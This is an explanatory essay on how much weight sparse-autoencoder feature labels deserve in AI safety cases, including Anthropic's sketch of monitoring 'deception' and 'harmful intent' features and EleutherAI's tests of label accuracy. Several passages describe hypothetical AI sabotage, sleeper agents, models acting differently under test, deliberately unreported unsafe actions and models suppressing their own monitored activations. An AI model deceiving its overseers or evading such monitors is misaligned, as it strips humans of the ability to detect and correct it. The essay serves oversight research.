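# What Evidentiary Weight Feature Labels Should Carry in AI Safety Cases

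## Feature labels, safety cases and the weight of evidence

A feature label is a short description of one recurring pattern in the internal activity of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers find these patterns, called features, by training a second, smaller network on the numbers the model computes internally. Another language model usually writes the labels. Some labels name harmless things, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Others name things a developer would want to know about, such as secrecy or deception, and these labels are now used in arguments about safety. In these arguments, a developer monitors the features with worrying labels while the model runs, finds that none become active, and offers this as a reason to believe that the model is safe to use.

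How much weight a feature label should carry in a safety case depends on how features and their labels are produced, and on what the absence of a signal from any detector can prove.

### From activations to features

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, the activation, which later layers use to work out the next word. Interpreting one position in the list (a "neuron") at a time, by finding the texts that make its number large, mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a small model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

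The usual explanation is superposition. A model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, but any one passage involves only a few of them. Training can therefore represent each concept as a combination of neurons, or a direction in the space of possible activations, and let these combinations overlap. The overlaps rarely cause problems for the model because few concepts are present at once, but they make individual neurons hard to interpret. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether it is fundamentally true or merely useful.

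A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network meant to undo the overlap. It learns to reconstruct an activation from a much longer list of numbers, almost all of which are zero. Each entry in the list is a feature, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features.

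The first layer of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature i is on:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation, eᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature thus stays off unless the activation matches its weights closely enough. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

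x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large sample of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the copying error. The right-hand term penalizes each active feature in proportion to how much it contributes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by making the fᵢ tiny and the directions huge.) Raising λ makes the copy use fewer features but also makes it less accurate. With the λ that Templeton and colleagues chose, fewer than 300 features were active for the average token, and the copies accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the dictionary didn't capture.

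The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It includes no term for meaning, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a feature corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

### How a feature gets its label

Features have numbers but no names when training ends, and nobody can read through millions of them to label them. A way to automate the labeling dates from 2023, before SAEs were in wide use. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write and grade an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Most explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons got one that scored at least 0.8. The method turned out to work much better on features than on neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) published an open version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large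 Language Models*, and writing labels for a million features with it costs about $200.

Paulo and colleagues first run the model and its SAE over some 10 million tokens of ordinary text and record where each feature activates. They then sample texts from the whole range of activation strengths. Many labelling efforts keep only the texts with the strongest activations, which tends to produce crisp labels that fit those texts but miss the weaker ones. Next, they give a language model 40 short excerpts for one feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask it for a concise description of what the excerpts share. Finally, they give a model only this label and a batch of excerpts, and ask it to pick out those on which the feature is active. Its success gives an explanation score, which measures how well the label predicts the feature.

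The labels vary in how specific they are. One is "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which a reader could apply to a new text with little doubt. Another covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, so it rules out very little.

Feature number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues shows the procedure at its best. The texts that activate it most include a remark about a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge and a traveller's plan to see the bridge before sunset, so the label is easy to guess. The researchers tested it by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger model of the same family, grade about 1,000 texts that activated the feature on how well they fitted the description. Texts that activated it strongly fitted well throughout, while those that activated it weakly tended towards other San Francisco landmarks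 and similar bridges. The researchers also forced the feature to ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This kind of intervention, called steering, provides evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, which no collection of texts can supply.

The grading, though, shows only that when the feature is on, the bridge is usually there. An argument from silence needs the converse, that when the bridge is there, the feature is on, and the evidence for this is thin even for a bridge. Templeton and colleagues fed the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and each time this feature had the highest average activation. They reported that going beyond this basic check was difficult, because it is hard to produce texts about a concept without bias and a feature may represent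 something narrower than its label suggests. Deception is much more abstract than a bridge, and they report that the problem gets worse as features become more abstract.

Arabic script is one of the few subjects for which a computer can check both whether a feature is on only when the subject is present and whether it is on every time, because software can recognise the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens that Bricken and colleagues used for training, and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script feature was on, which is an excellent result on the first test. In a random sample of texts, however, the feature stayed off at all five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different feature came on instead. Anyone monitoring only the main feature would have missed one of the most common elements of written Arabic.

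For most features no such check exists. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as circular, because language models both write and grade the labels, and no ground truth exists to settle the matter when different models give the same feature contradictory labels, as they often do. A label's plausibility offers little reassurance. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people can find plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions, and they want every description treated as a hypothesis until it has passed its own test.

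### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Other industries, including car making and healthcare, later adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now provide for them in their safety policies.

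Since 2014, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps, which feed drugs and other fluids into patients at a controlled rate. The manufacturer must make a claim about the device, give an argument for the claim, and supply evidence for the argument, according to a summary by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. For example, air in the line can harm the patient, so the manufacturer might claim that the pump will not deliver a dangerous amount of air. The argument would be that a sensor detects any bubble above a certain size, and that the pump then stops and sounds an alarm before the bubble reaches the patient. The evidence could include bench tests with bubbles of known size at every flow rate and records of how often the sensor fails.

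The argument, the middle part, connects the evidence to the claim. Without the account of sensor, stop and alarm, nobody could tell whether the bench tests bear on the patient. Feakins and colleagues fault one published AI safety case for attaching evidence to a claim without such an argument. A developer who reports silent features and concludes that the model is safe makes the same omission. Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases rely on the developer's failure to find a problem at the end of the process. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are a small part of the case for its safety.

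A safety case must also disclose its weak points. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors in *Safety cases* that a case should identify areas of significant optimism, uncertainty or weakness and give a balanced picture of what its owner knows. For an infusion pump, the alarm's reliability would be an obvious area to include, because the FDA lists alarm failure among the problems that users report most often.

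### What the silence of an alarm is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone who is weighing a claim. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

Multiplying the odds in favour of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the evidence is worthless, however impressive it looks.

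Suppose air gets into the line in 5% of infusions, so the odds of a clear line are 19 to 1. A good alarm sounds for 95% of bubbles and 2% of clear lines. The probability that it stays silent is 0.98 if the line is clear and 0.05 if it is not, a ratio of nearly 20, so its silence lowers the risk of air from 5% to under 0.3%. A poor alarm with the same false alarm rate sounds for only 30% of bubbles. The ratio is then 0.98 divided by 0.70, or 1.4. Its silence lowers the risk only to about 3.6%, so the nurse learns very little from it.

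The nurse should still run when the poor alarm sounds, because the likelihood ratio in favour of air is then 0.30 divided by 0.02, which is 15. A detector can be informative when it goes off and nearly useless when it doesn't, so testing one property doesn't establish the other. The figures for the Arabic-script feature give a likelihood ratio of more than 3,000 in favour of Arabic when the feature is on. Judging what it means when the feature is off requires the miss rate, the share of Arabic tokens on which it stays off. A full safety case has to combine many such judgements, and engineers have several competing methods for doing so, but none can make up for not knowing the miss rate.

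### Three statements in one sentence

"No deception feature activated" can mean that a number stayed below a threshold, that the model did not represent deception, or that the model did not deceive. Only the first comes directly from the measurement.

Even the number depends on someone's choice of features, layer, texts and activation threshold. Templeton and colleagues found separate features for secrecy, for treacherous turns, for influence and manipulation, and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. A list of "deception features" could reasonably include all of these or none. Once the developer has written down these choices, however, anyone with access to the model and the dictionary can repeat the measurement and check the result.

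To infer what the model represented from feature labels, one has to assume that the dictionary contains a feature for every form deception takes inside the model, and that the labels correctly identify those features. But a dictionary can lack features for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs on request, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The missing concepts tended to be rare. They estimated that a dictionary would need something like a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature through a combination of others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. A particular way of misleading a user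 could likewise be spread across features whose labels are all innocuous.

Whether the model deceived anyone is a question about its conduct, and deceptive conduct and the representation of deception can each occur without the other. A model needs to represent deception to summarise a spy novel, but it deceives nobody by doing so. The texts that most strongly activate the secrecy and betrayal features are largely dialogue and forum posts about other people's schemes. Templeton and colleagues accordingly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and they state that their work does not show any of these features to be useful for safety. It would be odd if no deception-related feature activated in a model that can discuss deception.

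A model can also give a false answer while the relevant feature has a label that doesn't mention deception. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a model of its design cannot do, and it replied as though it had complied. They found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they set this feature to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. The feature was clearly related to the false answer, but a developer who searched the labels for "deception" would have missed it.

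## Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case built on silent features

In November 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, sketched a full argument from silent features in his post *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. Anthropic's safety policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) by the harm they could do. ASL-4 covers models that people could misuse to cause a catastrophe, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and models that could replicate in the real world or do AI research on their own. The developer of a weaker model can argue that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. At ASL-4 the developer can no longer argue this and has to show that the model will not cause a catastrophe even though it could.

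The post was a planning exercise, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* as three hypothetical arguments. Grosse concluded that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Only the first sketch relies on features. The second assumes that the model may be hostile and focuses on limiting the damage it can do, and the third concerns whether training rewarded deception. About a year later, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report on such risks in models it had deployed. Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that work on real deployments exposed constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed. The first sketch is still useful because Grosse spelled out the steps between "no feature activated" and "the model is safe", so critics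 can say which step they doubt.

### How the argument works

The sketch addresses the risk of sabotage, in which a model might damage the organisation that uses it or undermine the people and systems that oversee it. A model capable of sabotage may also be able to behave well whenever it recognises a test, so its outputs during testing could reveal nothing. The sketch relies on the hope that the model's internal activity would reveal the risk. Anthropic had described the intuition behind this hope in *Simple Probes can Catch Sleeper Agents* in April 2024, suggesting that a model may be unable to act deceptively without in some sense "thinking" about deception.

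In Grosse's sketch, the developer trains a sparse autoencoder, or uses a similar method, and chooses two groups of features to monitor. High-concern features represent things with almost no innocent use, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and should rarely activate in ordinary work. Medium-concern features represent things that are a problem only in certain contexts, such as deception, which is acceptable when a model is playing a shady car salesman.

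Monitoring covers both internal and external use of the model, and people analyse a session in detail when it raises an alarm. If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, the developer promises to "discontinue the model and roll back to a weaker model". Because a rollback would be expensive, this promise makes the argument more credible than a report of silent features with no consequences attached. It also gives the developer a reason to prefer features that stay silent, and a feature that never activates satisfies the rule even if it cannot detect what it is supposed to detect.

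The rollback rule does little against a single act of sabotage, which may need only one session. Protection against that comes from analysing the flagged session. One commenter on the post pointed out that the case should therefore also state explicitly that analysts would reliably recognise serious misbehaviour in a flagged session and would stop it before it did harm.

The central claim is that the model will be unable to commit sabotage or undermine oversight without triggering the monitoring, so the absence of an alarm implies the absence of sabotage. This is far stronger than a claim that sabotage usually triggers an alarm. If it were exactly true, silence would never occur during sabotage, and the likelihood ratio of silence would have no upper limit. With any miss rate m above zero, the ratio cannot exceed 1/m, which is 100 for a miss rate of 1%, 5 for 20%, and 2 for 50%.

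Most of the support for the claim would come from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault. In the main test, called ablation, researchers take a model organism that commits sabotage, hold the suspect feature at zero while the model runs, and see whether the sabotage stops. If it does, they conclude that the feature helps cause the sabotage.

Researchers also steer the model, turning the relevant features up or down to find out whether it behaves differently when it classifies its situation as a test. A commenter questioned why the safety case needs this step, given that monitoring continues after release. The step is probably needed because researchers gather all their evidence about the features during testing. If a model acts differently in tests, its internal activity may differ there too, and a feature that detected every case in testing might miss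 cases after release.

Finally, Grosse proposed checking the whole method with red-team/blue-team contests. The red team would try to build a model organism that misbehaves in one specific context and gets past every test, and the blue team would try to catch it.

All of this depends on the developer having kept the monitored features out of the training objective. If training penalised a model whenever its deception feature activated, the model could learn either to stop deceiving or to deceive without activating the feature, and monitoring the feature would not reveal which had happened. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover this kind of development decision, and a developer using silent features as evidence would have to document it.

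### Finding a feature that almost never activates

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find a feature of high concern. An SAE generally learns only features that occur in the texts it trains on, and labelling a feature usually requires examples of it activating. A feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan should almost never activate in ordinary use, and if it activated often, the developer would have to withdraw the model.

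Rough arithmetic shows how demanding the rollback rule is. Suppose a model processes a billion tokens a day, and that a "handful" means five activations in a year. The rule would then allow about one false alarm per 73 billion tokens. A detector that matched the Arabic-script feature's likelihood ratio of about 3,000 and caught every instance of its target would still give about 333 false alarms per million tokens, or more than 300,000 a day. A high-concern feature would need a false alarm rate roughly twenty million times lower. The developer could close part of this gap by raising the threshold at which an activation counts, but that would also hide weak activations that are genuine.

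The search therefore has to go beyond ordinary use, and Goldowsky-Dill discussed ways to do this. Researchers could train the SAE on the base model, before safety training, and hope that its features carry over to the finished model. They could also feed the model transcripts of harmful behaviour it did not produce and record the activations, as Fabien Roger had done in earlier work on probes. This second method yields plenty of examples, but they come from a model reading about sabotage, and the feature has to work when the model commits sabotage itself.

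Researchers could also ask the model to behave badly. Goldowsky-Dill thought this probably wouldn't be enough for high-concern features, because developers want a model to refuse catastrophic actions even when told to take them. Better safety training will therefore leave researchers with fewer examples. The last option is to disturb the model's activations until it misbehaves. Mack and Turner had a method like this that could uncover sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears. But it isn't clear how to learn features from a model in this artificial state and then apply them to the model in its normal state.

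Features of medium concern are easier to find because harmless examples exist. A researcher could find a deception feature in role-play and bluffing games, then check whether it also activates when the model assures a user that code with a hidden flaw is safe. Goldowsky-Dill insisted that somebody would have to test this transfer. The feature might represent playing a deceitful character rather than lying in earnest.

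He also suggested working through specific cases, which test a feature in different ways. One is a scheming model that plants a hidden backdoor in the code of the server that runs it. Such a model has a plan, which a feature for harmful intent could detect. Another is a model whose training data someone has poisoned so that it misbehaves on a certain trigger. It may produce a trained response with no plan for the feature to detect. A third is a model that should be checking another model's work and deliberately fails to report an unsafe action. The feature would have to distinguish this deliberate omission from an honest oversight. Overall, he thought researchers could probably collect enough evidence to think that a feature is likely to carry over to real use, but would struggle to become highly confident.

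Grosse agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem and might not be possible. If no single feature was a clear enough sign of malign behaviour, a rule could combine several. In his example, an alarm goes off when a feature for harmful intent is active but the features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. He added that a variant of the case could use circuits, which are groups of features that work together, instead of individual features.

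A combined rule of this kind would deal with the false alarms because it makes an exception for fiction, which is presumably one of the most common reasons for a model to represent a harmful plan. But the exception can only remove alarms, so the rule cannot catch any sabotage that the intent feature alone would have missed, and it may miss some that the feature would have caught. For example, if a model treated its real conduct as part of a story, the alarm would not go off. The rule also depends on several labels being correct, whereas the original depended on only one.

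### What ablation can show

Another commenter disputed the central claim. If ablating a feature stops a model organism from committing sabotage in every trial, that is some evidence that the feature contributes to sabotage. But the commenter saw no reason to call it strong evidence, let alone to conclude that sabotage is impossible without the feature. An unknown combination of other features might also cause sabotage, the researchers might have overlooked a relevant feature, or the behaviour might arise from a mechanism that features describe badly. The commenter also expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, because a more capable model can presumably find more ways to commit sabotage.

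The logic of this objection is sound. An ablation experiment can show that one model needed one feature to carry out one set of tasks, but the safety case makes a claim about a different model and every way that model could commit sabotage. More ablations on more model organisms narrow this gap, though they don't test methods of sabotage that none of those organisms used.

Ablation also tests only indirectly whether a feature is useful for monitoring. A feature could activate on every act of sabotage as a by-product, and ablating it would change nothing. Researchers who kept only the features that pass an ablation test would discard this useful signal. Removing a feature may also damage the model so much that it can no longer do anything complicated, including sabotage, so researchers have to check that the model can still do its ordinary work. A causal test does have an advantage, because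 a by-product may disappear when circumstances change, while a behaviour that truly depends on a feature cannot occur without it. But how much evidence a feature's silence provides depends on the detection rate, the share of sabotage episodes in which the feature activates, and researchers can measure that on model organisms without ablating anything.

A third commenter defended the approach under two strict conditions. The researchers would have to find a feature that is necessary for every case of defection (the model turning against its developer) in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and they would have to find it with very little optimisation on those cases. The commenter would then be more than roughly 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model in real use.

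The second condition reduces the risk that a feature passes by chance. Suppose researchers have ten episodes of sabotage and ten of honest work, and search a dictionary of 34 million features for one that is on in all of the former and none of the latter. If each feature were on at random in half of the episodes, it would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of passing, or about one in a million, and about 32 features would pass. Real features aren't on at random, and an ablation test would remove many of the false matches. Still, a feature that researchers choose because it is labeled "intent to deceive", and which then turns out to work, is much better evidence than one they found by searching for whatever worked. A label can add weight here because researchers who use it to choose a feature are making a prediction before they see the result.

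The commenter estimated that the monitoring would reduce risk more than fivefold, provided that a detection gave the developer compelling proof and led to a shutdown. The estimate follows from the 80% figure, because stopping four attempts in five leaves a fifth of the risk. Silence would then give a likelihood ratio of about 5 against sabotage, enough to lower a 1% suspicion to about 0.2%. That would be a valuable safeguard, but it would fall well short of Grosse's claim that the model will be unable to commit sabotage unnoticed. The reply therefore replaces the necessity claim with a claim that the detection rate is high.

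Repeated attempts would not necessarily improve the odds of detection, because the main reasons for a miss, such as a feature that does not cover the model's method of sabotage, would apply to every attempt. In the worst case, the probability of setting off the alarm stays at 80% however often the model tries. If each attempt instead had an independent 80% chance of setting off the alarm, three attempts would set it off at least once with a probability of 99.2%.

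The same commenter doubted that anyone would find a feature that met both conditions, and worried about false alarms even if someone did. The model organisms might also undermine the test by coordinating to route their sabotage through one feature, making it look necessary when it wasn't. The commenter thought this would be hard for models at ASL-4, but wanted an evaluation to confirm it. For this threat the commenter preferred untrusted monitoring, in which a capable but possibly untrustworthy model checks the other model's actions.

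### From model organisms to a model in use

One commenter noted that the sketch has only three model organisms, and guessed that even if the monitoring caught all three, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing completely on the real model. A simple calculation supports the worry. A method that works on only two out of three misaligned models will pass all three tests about 30% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes eight model organisms, or 59 if the method fails on only one misaligned model in twenty.

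Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are valid only if the model organisms are a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong. In practice, researchers build models with the faults they know how to produce. Goldowsky-Dill thought it was feasible to make models with poisoned training data, since sleeper agents already existed, but difficult to make a realistic schemer. A developer could instead wait to catch the first model that really schemes and study that one, but he called this a risky game. Grosse took no position on where the model organisms should come from.

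The real model might also learn to keep its features from activating. Grosse thought that a model which had never received a training signal about its own activations could not work out how to manipulate them without abilities well beyond what he considered plausible. He noted that a real safety case would have to justify this claim, and he had no clear picture of how. A commenter proposed an experiment, already possible in 2024, that would ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating the Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and would test whether larger models do this better than smaller ones. The experiment needs few resources, and improvement with model size would give early warning that silent features were becoming weaker evidence of safety.

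*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still calls it unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural testing does not catch well.

### Five premises

The objections attack different steps, and it helps to separate them. Silent features show that a model did not commit sabotage only if all of the following premises hold:

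1. The dictionary contains a feature for the behaviour. Grosse left this open for features of high concern, and they are the ones for which it is hardest to satisfy, because they are so rare.
2. The feature's label is right. A feature labelled "harmful intent" that in fact responds to stories about villains would stay silent during real sabotage, and its silence would be reassuring for no reason.
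3. The feature activates whenever the behaviour occurs. This is the necessity claim. A correct label does not establish it, since a feature can respond only to deception and still miss most deception.
4. What held in testing also holds in deployment. The evidence comes from model organisms and staged situations, while the conclusion concerns another model, doing real work, that may be able to tell the difference.
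5. Nothing has made the feature or its label misleading. Training that penalises the feature could do so, and so could a model that manipulates its own activations.

Silence loses most of its value as evidence if any one of these fails, even if the others hold. The failures also look the same to the developer, because a missing feature, a mislabelled feature and a feature the model has learned to avoid all leave the monitor silent.

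## EleutherAI's test of how well labels predict activations

Researchers can check a feature's label on ordinary text, without needing a misbehaving model. Explanation scoring tests one label at a time. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that works on open models, went further and used the labels in a model's feature dictionary to try to predict which features were active.

### How explanation scores work

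In May 2023, OpenAI scored its neuron labels by simulation, the oldest kind of score. A scoring model receives a label and a text, and predicts how strongly the neuron or feature activates at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The prompt usually gives the scoring model a toy example first. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), the example is a label about vowels and the letters a to f, with activations of 10 for a and e and 0 for the others.

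In a post from July 2024, EleutherAI discussed a feature that is on at the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose a labelling model calls this feature "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. In the sentence "They won't stop at the bus stop.", which has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one, the feature is on only at the first "stop". A scoring model that trusts the label predicts a 10 at both. The feature is on at one token, the label predicts two, and they agree on one, so the correlation is:

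r = (8·1 − 1·2) ÷ √[(8·1 − 1²)(8·2 − 2²)] = 6 ÷ √84 ≈ 0.65

The label scores 0.65 even though half of its positive predictions are wrong. It would get a perfect score on a text where "stop" occurs only once, after "won't".

Detection, the simpler task that Paulo and colleagues set, is to pick out the excerpts that activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 excerpts that activated it, spread evenly over the range of activation strengths, and 20 random excerpts that did not. The label "the word 'stop'" should score perfectly here, because all 50 active excerpts contain the word and the random ones almost certainly don't. A label that is too narrow scores lower. If 30 of the active excerpts contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop", using the label "'stop' after 'don't'" correctly classifies 60% of the active excerpts and 100% of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of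 the two rates, is 80%.

Fuzzing uses only excerpts that activate the feature, with some tokens marked in each. In five of every seven excerpts, the marked tokens are those where the feature is active, and in the other two they are chosen at random. The scoring model has to identify which excerpts are marked correctly. This reveals the weakness of a label like "refusing to give up", which might pick out the right excerpts without identifying the word that matters. But the label "the word 'stop'" passes this test too, unless a random mark lands on a second "stop".

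EleutherAI acknowledged that all these scores favour labels that cover everything a feature responds to, and that random counterexamples are a poor test of whether a label covers too much. For an argument from silence, a label that covers too much is the more dangerous error. A feature that responds only to stories about villains could have the label "harmful intent" and still score very well, because the label fits every text that activates the feature and few random texts contain harmful intent of any other kind.

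Detection and fuzzing have become popular largely because they are cheap. At 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with the small model GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by either detection or fuzzing. Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare, though. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores.

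None of these scores test what a feature does to the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature that activated on various function words and punctuation marks, but its labelling model could not identify a pattern in them. The feature made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. EleutherAI concluded that labels for such features need causal tests, citing Huang and colleagues (2023).

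### A language model with only the labels to go on

If labels described features completely, the SAE's encoder would be redundant. A language model could use the labels to predict from the text which features are active and how strongly, and the decoder could rebuild the activation from those predictions. The original model would behave almost the same with the rebuilt activation in place of its own.

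EleutherAI tried this on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and reported the results in a blog post, *Partially rewriting an LLM in natural language*. The post is undated but probably appeared in late 2024, because EleutherAI describes the labelling method of Paulo and colleagues, first published that October, as its most recent work, and a follow-up paper came out in January 2025.

In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder almost completely destroyed the model's performance. EleutherAI therefore split the task into three parts: recognising active features, recognising inactive ones, and estimating the strength of the active ones.

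For the first two parts, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, used feature labels to predict whether each feature was active at the last token of a 32-token excerpt of web text. The labels for each excerpt included those of every active feature and 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones.

The model identified 42% of the active features on average. This is the label recall, the share of a feature's real activations that a reader can predict from its label. For the middle half of excerpts, recall ranged from 28% to 54%. It fell to 34% when the labels were based only on the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

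The features that the model missed tended to be weakly active. Missing weak features does less harm to a reconstruction of Gemma's behaviour, which depends mostly on the strongest features. When only the strongest fifth of the active features were kept, Gemma's predictions differed from the original predictions by the same order of magnitude as when all were kept. The misses matter more for safety monitoring, because a weak activation of one particular feature may be the only sign of trouble.

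The labels did better on inactive features, about 90% of which the model correctly rejected. This sounds good until one counts the features. The dictionary has about 131,000, of which around 50 are on at any token, so a reader who went through all the labels would get roughly:

false positives: 0.10 × 131,000 ≈ 13,000

true positives: 0.42 × 50 ≈ 21

Only about one in 620 of the features that the reader expects to be on is actually on. A "yes" multiplies the odds that a feature is on by a respectable likelihood ratio of 4.2 (0.42 ÷ 0.10), but those odds start at about 1 to 2,600.

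Rejecting 99.9% of the inactive features would still leave 131 false positives, and rejecting 99.99% would leave 13. EleutherAI put the necessary rate somewhere between the two. A stricter threshold did not help, because the model was overconfident. Counting only features to which it gave a probability above 99.9% would still select about 170, and these would rarely include an active one. EleutherAI also checked whether the wrongly selected features had directions close to those of the active ones, and found little sign that they did.

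The model did worst at estimating how strongly features were activated. EleutherAI told it which features were active and asked only for a strength from 0 to 9. Its answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the real strengths, or 0.21 when the labels were made from the texts that activated the feature most strongly, so they accounted for less than 5% of the variation. A monitor usually raises an alarm when a feature passes some threshold, and a label evidently gives very little help in choosing that threshold.

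Labels with higher explanation scores, measured by detection and fuzzing, led to more correct answers for both active and inactive features, although the relation was not linear and flattened out at both ends. Telling the model each label's score raised recall to 57% or 58%, while replacing Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version raised it only to 44%. A score is therefore evidence about its label, and a developer who cites a label in a safety case without its score leaves out useful information.

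Some of the errors must come from the reader rather than the labels, but a much larger reader did only slightly better, which suggests that the labels lack much of the necessary information. The 42% figure is also an average over all kinds of features, many of them hard to put into words, on ordinary web text. A safety case would rely on a few features that somebody has examined closely, so recall for a feature labelled "deception" could be far higher or lower than 42%.

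The follow-up, *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), had a similar outcome. It used a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, and a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate one of the model's internal computations. The transcoder had 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. Using the labels, the reader correctly rejected only about 80% of the inactive features. Even a 99% rejection rate would have produced about 320 false positives, ten times the number of active features.

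Paulo and Belrose then adjusted the predictions so that each feature was on about as often as in reality. This removed many false positives, but also many correct answers. When every feature was simulated this way, the model did about as well as when the output of that computation was set to zero, so ignoring the labels and answering "off" every time would have worked nearly as well. Paulo and Belrose concluded that labels need to be more specific, and suggested writing them from pairs of very similar features so that each label has to state the difference.

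### What a good score can hide

A feature can get a high score even if the model has learned nothing. When researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, the resulting features could have explanation scores close to those from a fully trained model. This is probably because even a random network preserves information about which word it received, so a feature can respond to one particular word and get an accurate label. A high score shows that a label fits an activation pattern. A feature for harmful intent would also have to reflect something the model learned to compute, which the score doesn't establish.

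Explanation scores are also only weakly related to usefulness. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their explanation scores with how well their features steered the model towards a concept while it still wrote fluently and followed instructions. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the SAE with the better scores also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when they kept only the features with the largest effect on the model's next word.

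Part of the explanation may be that researchers choose features by which inputs activate them, then use them for their effect on the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) have Gemma complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard ranking put first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", whereas removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this case as an illustration, but the pattern held across four models. Predictions based on how features co-varied with the output got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of ablations that had an effect. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation, got it right in 91–97%.

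These results count mainly against treating a good label as evidence that the feature causes the behaviour, because a feature that steers badly could still be an excellent detector.

Human reviewers can find problems that scores miss. Kim and colleagues built DECODE as a tool for such reviews, and three interpretability researchers used it to sort all 16,384 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating texts, labels from three different language models, and three scores for each label. The researchers sorted the features into five categories:

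| Category | What is wrong | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | Nothing: the label fits the activating texts | None |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Label |
| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic, domain or tone | Label |
| Noisy activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | SAE |
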